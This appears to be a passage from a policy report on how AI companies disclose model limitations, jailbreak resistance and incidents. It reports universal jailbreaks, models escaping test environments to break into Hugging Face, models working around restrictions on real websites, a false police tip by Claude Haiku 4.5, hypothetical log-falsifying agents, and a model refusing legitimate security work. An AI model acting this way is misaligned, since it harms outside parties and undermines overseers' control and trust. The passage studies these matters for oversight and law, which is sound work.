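Another change concerned safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, criticised Anthropic for burying the disclosure in the 319-page system card. The safeguards affected only 0.03% of queries, but the reviewer argued that many more users would now suspect sabotage whenever they got a strange answer about machine learning. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, the revised safeguards pass such requests to an Opus model, so a user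 who had read only the 9 June version would have misunderstood what the product did.

Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the system card to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This was worth adding even if the model hadn't changed, because it affects how much weight readers should give to the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

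A new version of a model can also bring new failures. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 invents fewer facts and flatters users less than Sonnet 4.6. In cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's coding product, the new model refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones. A security team that upgraded because of the better scores could find the new model less useful for its ordinary work.

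Giving a model tools can change the consequences of a familiar failure, such as making things up. In Epoch AI's February test, an agent copying an article to a newsletter site made up the footnotes. If this had happened in a chat window, the author could have just deleted them. But the agent's cursor at one point hovered over the publish button, which could have sent the false footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

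Some limitations disappear. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Companies should remove warnings that no longer apply, because users who find several wrong may ignore the rest.

A company should rerun the relevant tests whenever it changes a model's weights, tools, default settings or safeguards, and revise the report before customers get the new version if the advice to users would change. If an update moves Corbel's error rate on photographed dosage tables from 6.2% to 5.5%, the advice stays the same and the new figure can wait for the next scheduled revision. But if the rate on typed tables rises from 0.8% to 3%, hospitals that switched to typed tables on Corbel's advice need to know before the update reaches them. If users discover a failure in an unchanged model that would change the advice,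 Corbel should publish a correction as soon as it has confirmed the problem.

Each revision should include its date and the exact model version, and the company should keep the old reports online. For example, a hospital investigating a wrong dose from March needs to see the warning that applied at the time.

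## Reporting how well safeguards hold against users

Some users, unlike the clinic that copies dosage tables, want Corbel's model to do what Corbel has tried to prevent. Companies publish two kinds of evidence about how well their safeguards hold against such users. Before release, testers attack the safeguards and record how often they get through. After release, the company describes what it has caught real users doing. Readers can easily confuse the two. A company might ban thousands of accounts because its filters are weak or because its monitoring is excellent, and readers can't tell which from the number of bans.

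### A success rate needs an attempt count

Suppose Corbel writes in its system card that only 1% of attempts to get past its pathogen filter succeeded. That sounds reassuring, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt has the same 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

So a patient attacker would probably get through. With 10 attempts the chance is just under 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%.

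Real attempts usually aren't independent, so the share of attackers who succeed within 100 attempts can be far below or above 63%. Suppose one attacker in ten has an approach that works 10% of the time, and the other nine have approaches that never work. Corbel would still measure a 1% success rate per attempt, but only about 10% of the attackers would succeed within 100 attempts each. Attackers who learn from each refusal, however, would do better than 63%. Corbel can also limit the number of attempts. If it suspends an account after five, a person with one account has about a 5% chance of succeeding, but someone with 20 accounts still gets 100 attempts. Corbel would do better to measure how many attackers succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts than to leave readers to estimate this from a single rate.

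Published figures on how often safeguards fail vary a lot. In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, tested four language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, the models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers ran the same attacks five times in a row. If the five tries were independent, a success rate of 37% per try would be enough to produce the 90% figure. The business magazine Raconteur later reported on AISI evaluations of 22 models, in which 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is a rate of about 3.4%, but all 22 models were vulnerable. The difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure how much safeguards improved, because the attacks and the way of counting were different.

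A company also has to define what counts as a successful attempt to get around its safeguards. If a model agrees to help and then gives a vague or incorrect procedure, it has failed to refuse but may not have helped much. Corbel could count every failure to refuse, or only complete and accurate answers. Both are defensible, but the second gives a lower success rate, so readers need to know which one Corbel used.

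### Hours of expert work

When safeguards are strong, the time an attacker needs to get past them is often more informative than a success rate. Attempts may nearly always fail until someone finds an approach that works and nearly always succeed afterward, so an average success rate doesn't describe either period.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, its experts needed 40 times as long to find one in the stronger of two models released six months apart. Xander Davies (2025), who leads an attack-simulation team at the institute, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, about the same ratio. Readers told only that testers had broken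 both models would miss almost all of this improvement.

Seven hours is still only a working day. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. The team attacks models for a living, so a novice would presumably need much longer to find a method, but may need only minutes to use one supplied by an expert. Corbel should therefore report separately how long testers took to find a method and how much skill someone would need to repeat it.

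The time it takes to get around safeguards also depends heavily on the request. According to Davies, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. It makes sense for companies to put the most effort into preventing the worst harms. But if Corbel tested only biology requests and reported that its safeguards had withstood five hours of expert attack, a reader worried about fraud would be badly misled. The company should list the kinds of request it tested and give a result for each.

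Readers can't assume that a more capable model is better protected. Davies found that benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he attributed gains in resistance to engineering investment. A company therefore needs to test the safeguards on each model it releases rather than cite results for an older one.

### Bug bounties

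Some companies pay outsiders to find weaknesses, which involves many more people than a testing team could employ. Anthropic published unusually full results from two such exercises on the filters described in its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*. In the first, it offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

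In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version online for about a week, with eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total.

The later result is consistent with the earlier one. By the same reasoning as for Corbel's 50 failed attempts at a laboratory task, no successes in 3,000 hours gives a 95% upper bound of about one success per 1,000 hours (3 ÷ 3,000). One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is well below that bound. It was accurate to say after the first exercise that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but a reader who took that to mean none existed would have been proved wrong within months.

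These bounty totals aren't comparable with the institute's five or seven hours because they add up the time of everyone who took part, including people who gave up quickly or had little relevant skill. The winner may have needed only a few days. To make the total useful, a company could publish how the hours were spread among participants, the participants' experience, and how long the successful ones took.

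A bounty's reward and rules also affect its result. A specialist who could earn more elsewhere may ignore a $15,000 prize, and a criminal with a working method has good reason to keep it secret. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions on biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign an agreement not to disclose their findings. This protects the details of an attack, but the public learns whether anyone succeeded only if OpenAI announces it.

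### Wrongful refusals

A company that reports a fall in successful attacks should always report the change in wrongful refusals too, since the easiest way to reduce either is to let the other rise. The version of Anthropic's filters that nobody defeated in the first bounty refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The company reported that a later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

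Small percentages can still affect many people. Suppose Corbel's service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a pathogen. The filter stops 95 of the 100 but also blocks 0.38% of the harmless conversations, which is about 38,000. Around one blocked conversation in 400 is a real attempt. If Corbel announced that it had "stopped 38,000 dangerous requests" in a day, the claim would be misleading because nearly all of those requests were harmless, and most came from people such as students and nurses.

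The average also doesn't show which users get refused. A refusal rate of 0.38% across all users could be 20% among virologists, who often ask about pathogens. Corbel could ask a group of working biologists to use the model for a week and report how often it refused their requests.

### What threat reports count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe real misuse of their deployed models in threat reports, which are mostly collections of cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that used false-front journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. It covered who was behind each operation, how they used OpenAI's models, and what impact they had. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covered two clusters of banned accounts that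 probably originated in China. One cluster had generated social media comments claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills.

Those comments show why a record of misuse can't replace a safeguard test. A single request for a post about electricity bills looks like thousands of legitimate ones, and a model has no good reason to refuse it. The problem is that one group is secretly producing the posts for many accounts, which a company can usually see only by looking at the accounts together. OpenAI's model could have passed every refusal test and still written the comments.

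Cases show what people actually try, but they give little idea of scale. A report that describes two operations may cover everything the company found or only the two it considered most interesting. When companies give numbers, they count different things. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network could include a few accounts or hundreds, so readers can't compare this figure with a count of accounts.

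Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified what their owners did using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It describes the 832 as "just a subset" of the accounts it banned, chosen because it had enough detail about them. The company concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. This may well be right, but the choice of accounts could exaggerate it, because an attacker who gets far into an operation leaves much more detail to analyse than someone a safeguard stops at the first request.

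Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the most recent report in the series, presents case studies of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards. To judge how well that worked, readers would need to know whether the methods used in these cases still succeed. A company could test this and report the results without describing the methods.

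Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, draws on broader evidence, covering misuse of both Gemini, its own model, and other companies' tools. For the May edition, Google also used the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. Investigators at a hacked company can find traces of any AI model, even if its developer didn't notice the misuse. But a case in Google's report may not involve Gemini, so the number of cases is a poor guide to how well Gemini's safeguards work.

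Google also sells protection against the attacks it describes. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google's short public summary of the November edition, reports that attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks and describes how a Google security product defends against them. This gives the company a reason to emphasise threats its product addresses, though it doesn't make the finding false.

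A company's statement that it has seen no attacks of some kind needs to be read as carefully as a test score of zero. In February, Google (2026) wrote that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled and well-resourced hacking groups, many of which work for states. These groups are also the most likely to avoid notice. In the same announcement, Google said it had disabled "associated accounts", a phrase that does not indicate how many.

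### Why a count of bans means little

Suppose Corbel and a rival each announce that they banned 1,000 accounts last year for attempted cyberattacks. Corbel has 10 million users and catches half of the abusive accounts, so about 2,000 accounts, or 0.02% of its users, were abusive. The rival has 1 million users and catches a tenth of the abusive accounts, so about 10,000, or 1%, were abusive. The two companies report the same number of bans even though the rival's rate of abuse is 50 times higher.

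To interpret the number, readers need to know how many people used the service and what share of the abuse the company detected. Companies can easily report the first, but few could state the second with confidence, because nobody can directly count the accounts that monitoring missed.

Changes in the number of banned accounts over time are just as hard to interpret. After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers and expanded its detection of high-risk behaviour. If it bans twice as many accounts next year, the cause could be more abuse or better detection. A company could separate the two by running its old detection methods alongside the new ones for a few months and reporting both counts.

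### Estimating the accounts nobody caught

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Corbel could use the same method to estimate how many abusive accounts it has, if it has two separate ways of finding them.

Suppose automated monitoring finds 120 abusive accounts and a team of investigators finds 80. Forty accounts are on both lists. Monitoring therefore found 40 of the investigators' 80 accounts, or half. If it also found half of all the abusive accounts, then its 120 are half of the total:

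120 × 80 ÷ 40 = 240

Together the two channels found 160 different accounts (120 + 80 − 40) and missed an estimated 80. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total is roughly 200 to 280.

Corbel can now say that it probably catches about two-thirds of its abusive accounts, which is far more informative than a count of 160 bans. But the estimate depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

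The most important assumption is that the channels work independently. If the investigators start from accounts that monitoring has already flagged, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If monitoring gets accounts banned before the investigators can find them, the estimate will be too high. For example, if bans kept the investigators from finding half of the accounts that would have been on both lists, and they found others to reach the same total of 80, the overlap would be 20 and the estimate would double to 480.

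The method also assumes that all accounts are about equally easy to find. Suppose another 300 abusive accounts have owners so careful that neither channel can detect them. Corbel would get the same lists and the same estimate of 240, although the true total would be 540. These careful users may also be the most dangerous, so Corbel should describe its result as an estimate of the abuse its methods can detect.

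Corbel must also identify the accounts correctly. If 20 of the accounts found only by monitoring belong to innocent people, the estimate falls to 200 (100 × 80 ÷ 40). One person with six accounts can distort the figures, since finding one account often leads investigators to the rest. The two channels must also cover the same period, because an account that closed before the investigators began could not have appeared on their list.

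Companies probably have the records they would need to try this. Anthropic found its 832 accounts through automated safeguards and investigations. Its *Threat Intelligence* page, which describes its general methods, also lists intelligence partners and open sources. Outside leads are especially valuable because they depend less on the company's own monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. In such a case, OpenAI could check how many of the accounts its own systems had already flagged.

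With three channels, Corbel could make a separate estimate from each pair. If the estimate was 240 accounts from monitoring and investigators but 600 from monitoring and outside leads, Corbel would have good reason to suspect that its investigators were relying on the monitoring. It could also hire people to imitate abusive users and count how many its systems caught. This would measure detection directly, but only for the kinds of abuse they thought of.

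An estimate like this one, with its assumptions stated, would also help the officials who read Model Reports under the EU's Code. A list of cases can show that people have got around a safeguard, but not how often.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these methods works well for a model whose weights are public, because someone who runs a downloaded copy leaves no record with the developer. A count of banned accounts, for example, would cover only people who use the model through the developer's own service. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that the developer is also less able to restrict access or update safeguards once people have copied the files widely.

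Refusals also offer weaker protection in open-weight models, because people who have the weights can change how the model behaves. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Some allow dangerous work without any attempt to get around their safeguards. When the UK institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3 was limited instead by its ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

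Reports on safeguards for a downloadable model therefore have to focus on what the model can do when nothing restrains it. Moonshot published such a figure in October 2026, shortly before releasing the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from two stages of training while keeping general programming tasks. It then compared the model with a version trained with that material left in. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released model solved 81%.

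This comparison is much more useful than a statement that Moonshot had "taken steps to reduce cyber risk", because it shows how little the removal achieved. The released model still solves about nine in ten of the tasks that the unfiltered version could. K3 scored only 33.3%, so its successor is far better at hacking even after the removal.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that both figures count a task as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts. More attempts would probably narrow the gap. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, six attempts would raise the scores to about 99% and 96%. The real gap would probably shrink less because some tasks are surely harder than others, but a person running the model at home can make far more than six attempts.

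Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, according to Maier. In the statement AsiaOne quoted, the company wrote that it did not want its open weights to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" further. It also argued that open models help organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

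Other downloadable models are a better comparison here than closed ones. A closed model may be better at hacking, but its developer can make it refuse, watch for abuse and ban the user. A slightly less able model that anyone can download and run unsupervised could be more useful to a criminal. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. If that is right, K3.1 Pro gives attackers little on this test that they could not already get, which is a stronger argument for Moonshot than the comparison with closed models. The argument doesn't help DeepSeek, though, and if every developer releases a model just below the strongest one available, the first to release a stronger model lets all the others release stronger ones too.

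The test also doesn't cover changes people make to the model after release. Moonshot removed the hacking material from training, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model on similar material. Before release, a developer can measure how well the removal holds up by giving a team a fixed budget to restore the ability and reporting the score they reach. The removal would be only a small obstacle to a determined group if a few thousand dollars of training took K3.1 Pro from 81% back to 90%, but it would protect against nearly everyone except governments and large companies if that took millions.

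After release, most of the evidence has to come from outside the developer. Businesses that host downloaded models for customers can monitor their own servers, and firms like Mandiant can identify a model from what an attacker leaves behind. The developer could collect these findings and publish them by model version. It could also publish the number of downloads, but this is a poor measure of how many people use the model, since one download can serve thousands of people or go unused.

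## Reporting incidents in which a model gets around its controls

When a model gets around controls inside its developer's own systems, outsiders often depend on the company to report it. American state laws and the EU's AI Act require companies to report such events only if they meet a legal definition. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and got into another company's systems, and California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

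### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
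- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Theft of weights and loss of control count as incidents only if someone is hurt. If a thief copied the weights of Corbel's model and sold them to a hostile government, Corbel wouldn't have to report the theft unless it led to an injury. If the model copied itself to a rented server and ran there for a month without injuring anyone, that wouldn't count as a loss-of-control incident either.

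The part about catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. The natural reading is that the actual harm has to reach that scale. But this part of the definition doesn't specify how much harm must occur, so a lawyer could argue that smaller harm counts if the event could foreseeably have been much worse.

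Deception is the only kind of incident that Corbel might have to report before it has caused any harm. If a coding agent openly edits a setting so that it can change a file it isn't allowed to touch, it has circumvented a control but hasn't deceived anyone. If it rewrites the log to hide the edit, it has used deception, but Corbel would still have to decide whether this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't define that phrase or "deceptive techniques".

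Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exclusion, companies might have to report what their models did in staged tests, such as the one in which o1 tried to disable its oversight, and they might then run fewer such tests. But the exclusion shouldn't apply if, for example, Corbel is testing its model's hacking skills and the model falsifies its logs unprompted, because Corbel designed that test to elicit hacking, not deception.

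New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition, as the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly show. In all three states, the duty applies to every frontier developer, even those too small to need a safety framework.

### How quickly companies must report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines by type of harm, while the states set one general deadline and a shorter one for emergencies. The EU figures below come from the Code.

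| Rules | Event | Deadline | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York (from 2027) | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
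| All three states | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering the risk |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learning of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Learning of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days | Learning of the model's involvement |
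| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Learning of the model's involvement |

When the reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. Suppose a Corbel engineer finds on 1 March 2027 that the model has falsified its logs, and an investigation confirms on 22 March that this was a critical safety incident. If "discovering" means confirming, California's deadline is 6 April. If the falsified logs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's deadline was 4 March, before the investigation had properly begun.

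The 24-hour rule has a gap that could be dangerous, because it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose Corbel learns that its model has got into a hospital's network and could switch off the ventilators, but nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived Corbel. Lives are at imminent risk, but the event may not meet any part of the definition, so SB 53 might not require Corbel to call anyone. Corbel would surely call anyway, but the purpose of a deadline is to make companies act when they might hesitate.

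The states also require much less detail than the EU. A California report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Corbel may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. Under the EU's Code, the first report also covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. Corbel must then update it at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report includes a root cause analysis, with the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to MLex (2025).

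The Code's deadlines bind only the companies that signed it, but the Act itself requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguished this duty from the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. If a hospital's triage system built on Corbel's model caused a death, Corbel and the firm that sold the system could each have to file a separate report.

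### General American disclosure law

Some incidents fall under laws that weren't written with AI in mind. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the main ones. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of determining that it is material to them. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal laws add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is.

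These laws protect investors, customers and people whose data leaks, so they cover a model's escape only if it harms one of those groups. Even then, a letter telling 10,000 people that someone accessed their email addresses could be accurate yet omit the most important fact, which is that an AI model broke in without being told to. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it.

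### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the July incident, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself disclosed the incident and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

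"Loss of control" seems a fair description of what happened, but the third part of California's definition also requires death or bodily injury, and no public account mentions any. The same requirement rules out the part about model weights. The second part concerns catastrophic risk. The intrusion resembles two of the three events that can make a risk catastrophic, since the models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human direction. But on the natural reading of that part, the intrusion would also have had to cause more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 injuries.

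That leaves the question of whether the model deceived anyone. A model that exploits a weakness in its test environment hasn't necessarily done so, but it probably has if it disguises its activity so that monitors miss it. Constantin writes that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the intrusion, but that alone doesn't show deception, because a company can also miss an escape when nobody is watching. The exclusion for evaluations would apply only if OpenAI had designed the test to elicit this kind of deception.

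The answer would then depend on whether the incident "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the damage was limited and that one intrusion at a software platform falls far short of a billion-dollar disaster. The counterargument is that models able to leave a secure environment and break into another company have demonstrated much of the capability such a disaster would require. Both readings are reasonable, and the law gives no test for choosing between them.

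State officials said the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the State Assembly's privacy committee, later said it was unclear whether the law had required a report of any of the year's incidents (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). The officials' reading is the more natural one, but the fourth part of the law's definition gives some support to the office's doubt. New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped, because deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition.

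The general American laws would probably not have produced a useful report either. They would have required breach notices only if the intruders reached the kinds of personal information they protect, and Hugging Face, the victim, would probably have had to send those notices.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The Code explicitly lists cyberattacks and sets no minimum number of casualties. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all.

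Companies arguing that they need not report an escape would likely rely on two parts of the Act. It exempts research and testing that companies do before placing a model on the market, which is when models often escape. Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights duties, but doesn't mention cyberattacks. The Code adds cyberattacks, yet its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. An incident in which a model read a company's private files and damaged nothing might therefore fall under the Code's five-day deadline without being a serious incident under the Act.

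The uncertainty has already affected another case, an incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it.

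Companies also did not always tell officials enough when they notified them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, reports that the AI Office sent formal questions to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

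### A false tip to the police

Less dramatic incidents can be even harder to fit into the definition. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

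In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune covered the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. Nobody was injured, and a false tip is far from a catastrophe. The tip may have been deceptive, but the fourth part covers only deception "against the frontier developer", and here the target was the police. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so Haiku 4.5 may also have been trained with too little computation to be a frontier model. California encourages but doesn't require companies to report incidents with smaller models.

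A shorter deadline might not have shortened the delay much. The two months include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to report it, and every deadline in the table starts when the company learns something. If noticing took seven of the eight weeks, even a 24-hour limit would have saved less than a week.

The police also needed to be told about the incident, but neither set of rules requires a developer to notify an organisation its model has affected. State reports go to a state agency, and EU reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. If the tip had named a real person, detectives could have spent weeks investigating someone innocent even if the developer had filed an accurate report on time, because the report would have been confidential and held by another office.

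### Proposals to widen the rules

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to identify which agent did something;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
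6. test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

The second recommendation would close a gap in the state laws, which define a frontier model by how much computation a company "trained" it with. If Corbel's main model escapes partway through training, after 9 × 10^25 operations, Corbel is already a frontier developer, but the model arguably isn't a frontier model yet.

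Better identification and record-keeping would help most when outsiders notice an incident first. A company that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether it is a person or an agent, or which developer's model the agent runs on. Merken and Scarcella mention other incidents in which the involvement of OpenAI-linked agents is only an allegation by outside researchers. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, it may be impossible to settle such an allegation, or to trace a false tip that surfaces after two months to its source.

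According to GovAI, voluntary investigations of some incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, produced concrete lessons about what must change, but their limited scope left important questions open. EU rules don't require outside investigations or make developers share what they learn with each other. This matters because several companies had breakouts within weeks of each other, and a weakness in one company's test environment may well exist in another's.

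OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 in August, writing that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models circumventing a developer's internal security.

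This definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion without requiring any injury. The word "could" might also make it cover failed attempts. But it wouldn't cover the false police tip, because filling in a public form doesn't require getting past any security. It also leaves out a model that deceives its own developer's monitors without affecting another organisation, though such deception could be an earlier and more useful warning.

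In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked officials for advice on extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the bill would also make companies disclose incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports lowering the threshold.

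Lowering the threshold to one death wouldn't by itself cover the Hugging Face incident, since nobody was hurt. But it would make the deception provision much broader, because a company could more easily conclude that a deceptive model had increased the risk of one death than the risk of more than 50. The separate requirement to disclose loss-of-control incidents matters more for cases in which a model escapes without deceiving its developer. The Legislature can start work on the bill in January 2027.

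A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella report that its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".

### Should companies have to report near misses?

Signatories of the EU's Code must already send the AI Office data on near misses, but only when they see a pattern that they can reasonably connect to a serious incident. Officials may therefore learn about these near misses only after harm has occurred.

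Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than disasters. Suppose Corbel's agents get past a control 100 times a year, and one time in 200 this causes serious harm, or once every two years. If a fix halves the risk, near misses should fall to about 50 within a year, which is far too large a drop to be chance. With serious incidents alone, Corbel would need decades to tell whether the fix had worked. This assumes that both kinds of event have the same causes, which is more plausible for an agent that escapes onto the internet than for one that edits the wrong file.

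The practical problem is the number of reports. If Corbel's model produced 100 million responses a day, even a 0.01% rate of unwanted actions, the upper limit Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1, would mean 10,000 of them daily. No state office could read that many reports, and the important ones would be easy to miss.

Lawmakers could solve most of this by requiring individual reports only when a model gets past the last control the company was relying on, and quarterly totals by type for all other incidents. The false police tip would need its own report under this rule, because the recipient, rather than Anthropic, stopped it from doing harm. If an agent edited a forbidden setting and Corbel's monitoring caught it a minute later, the incident would only be counted in the quarterly total.

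Companies also have reason to fear that a candid report will be used as evidence against them. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so a report explaining how a model escaped could amount to an admission that the company broke that requirement. Corbel's lawyers would probably make the report as short and vague as the law allows. Under the Code, an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a little, but it doesn't stop officials from using the facts in the report.

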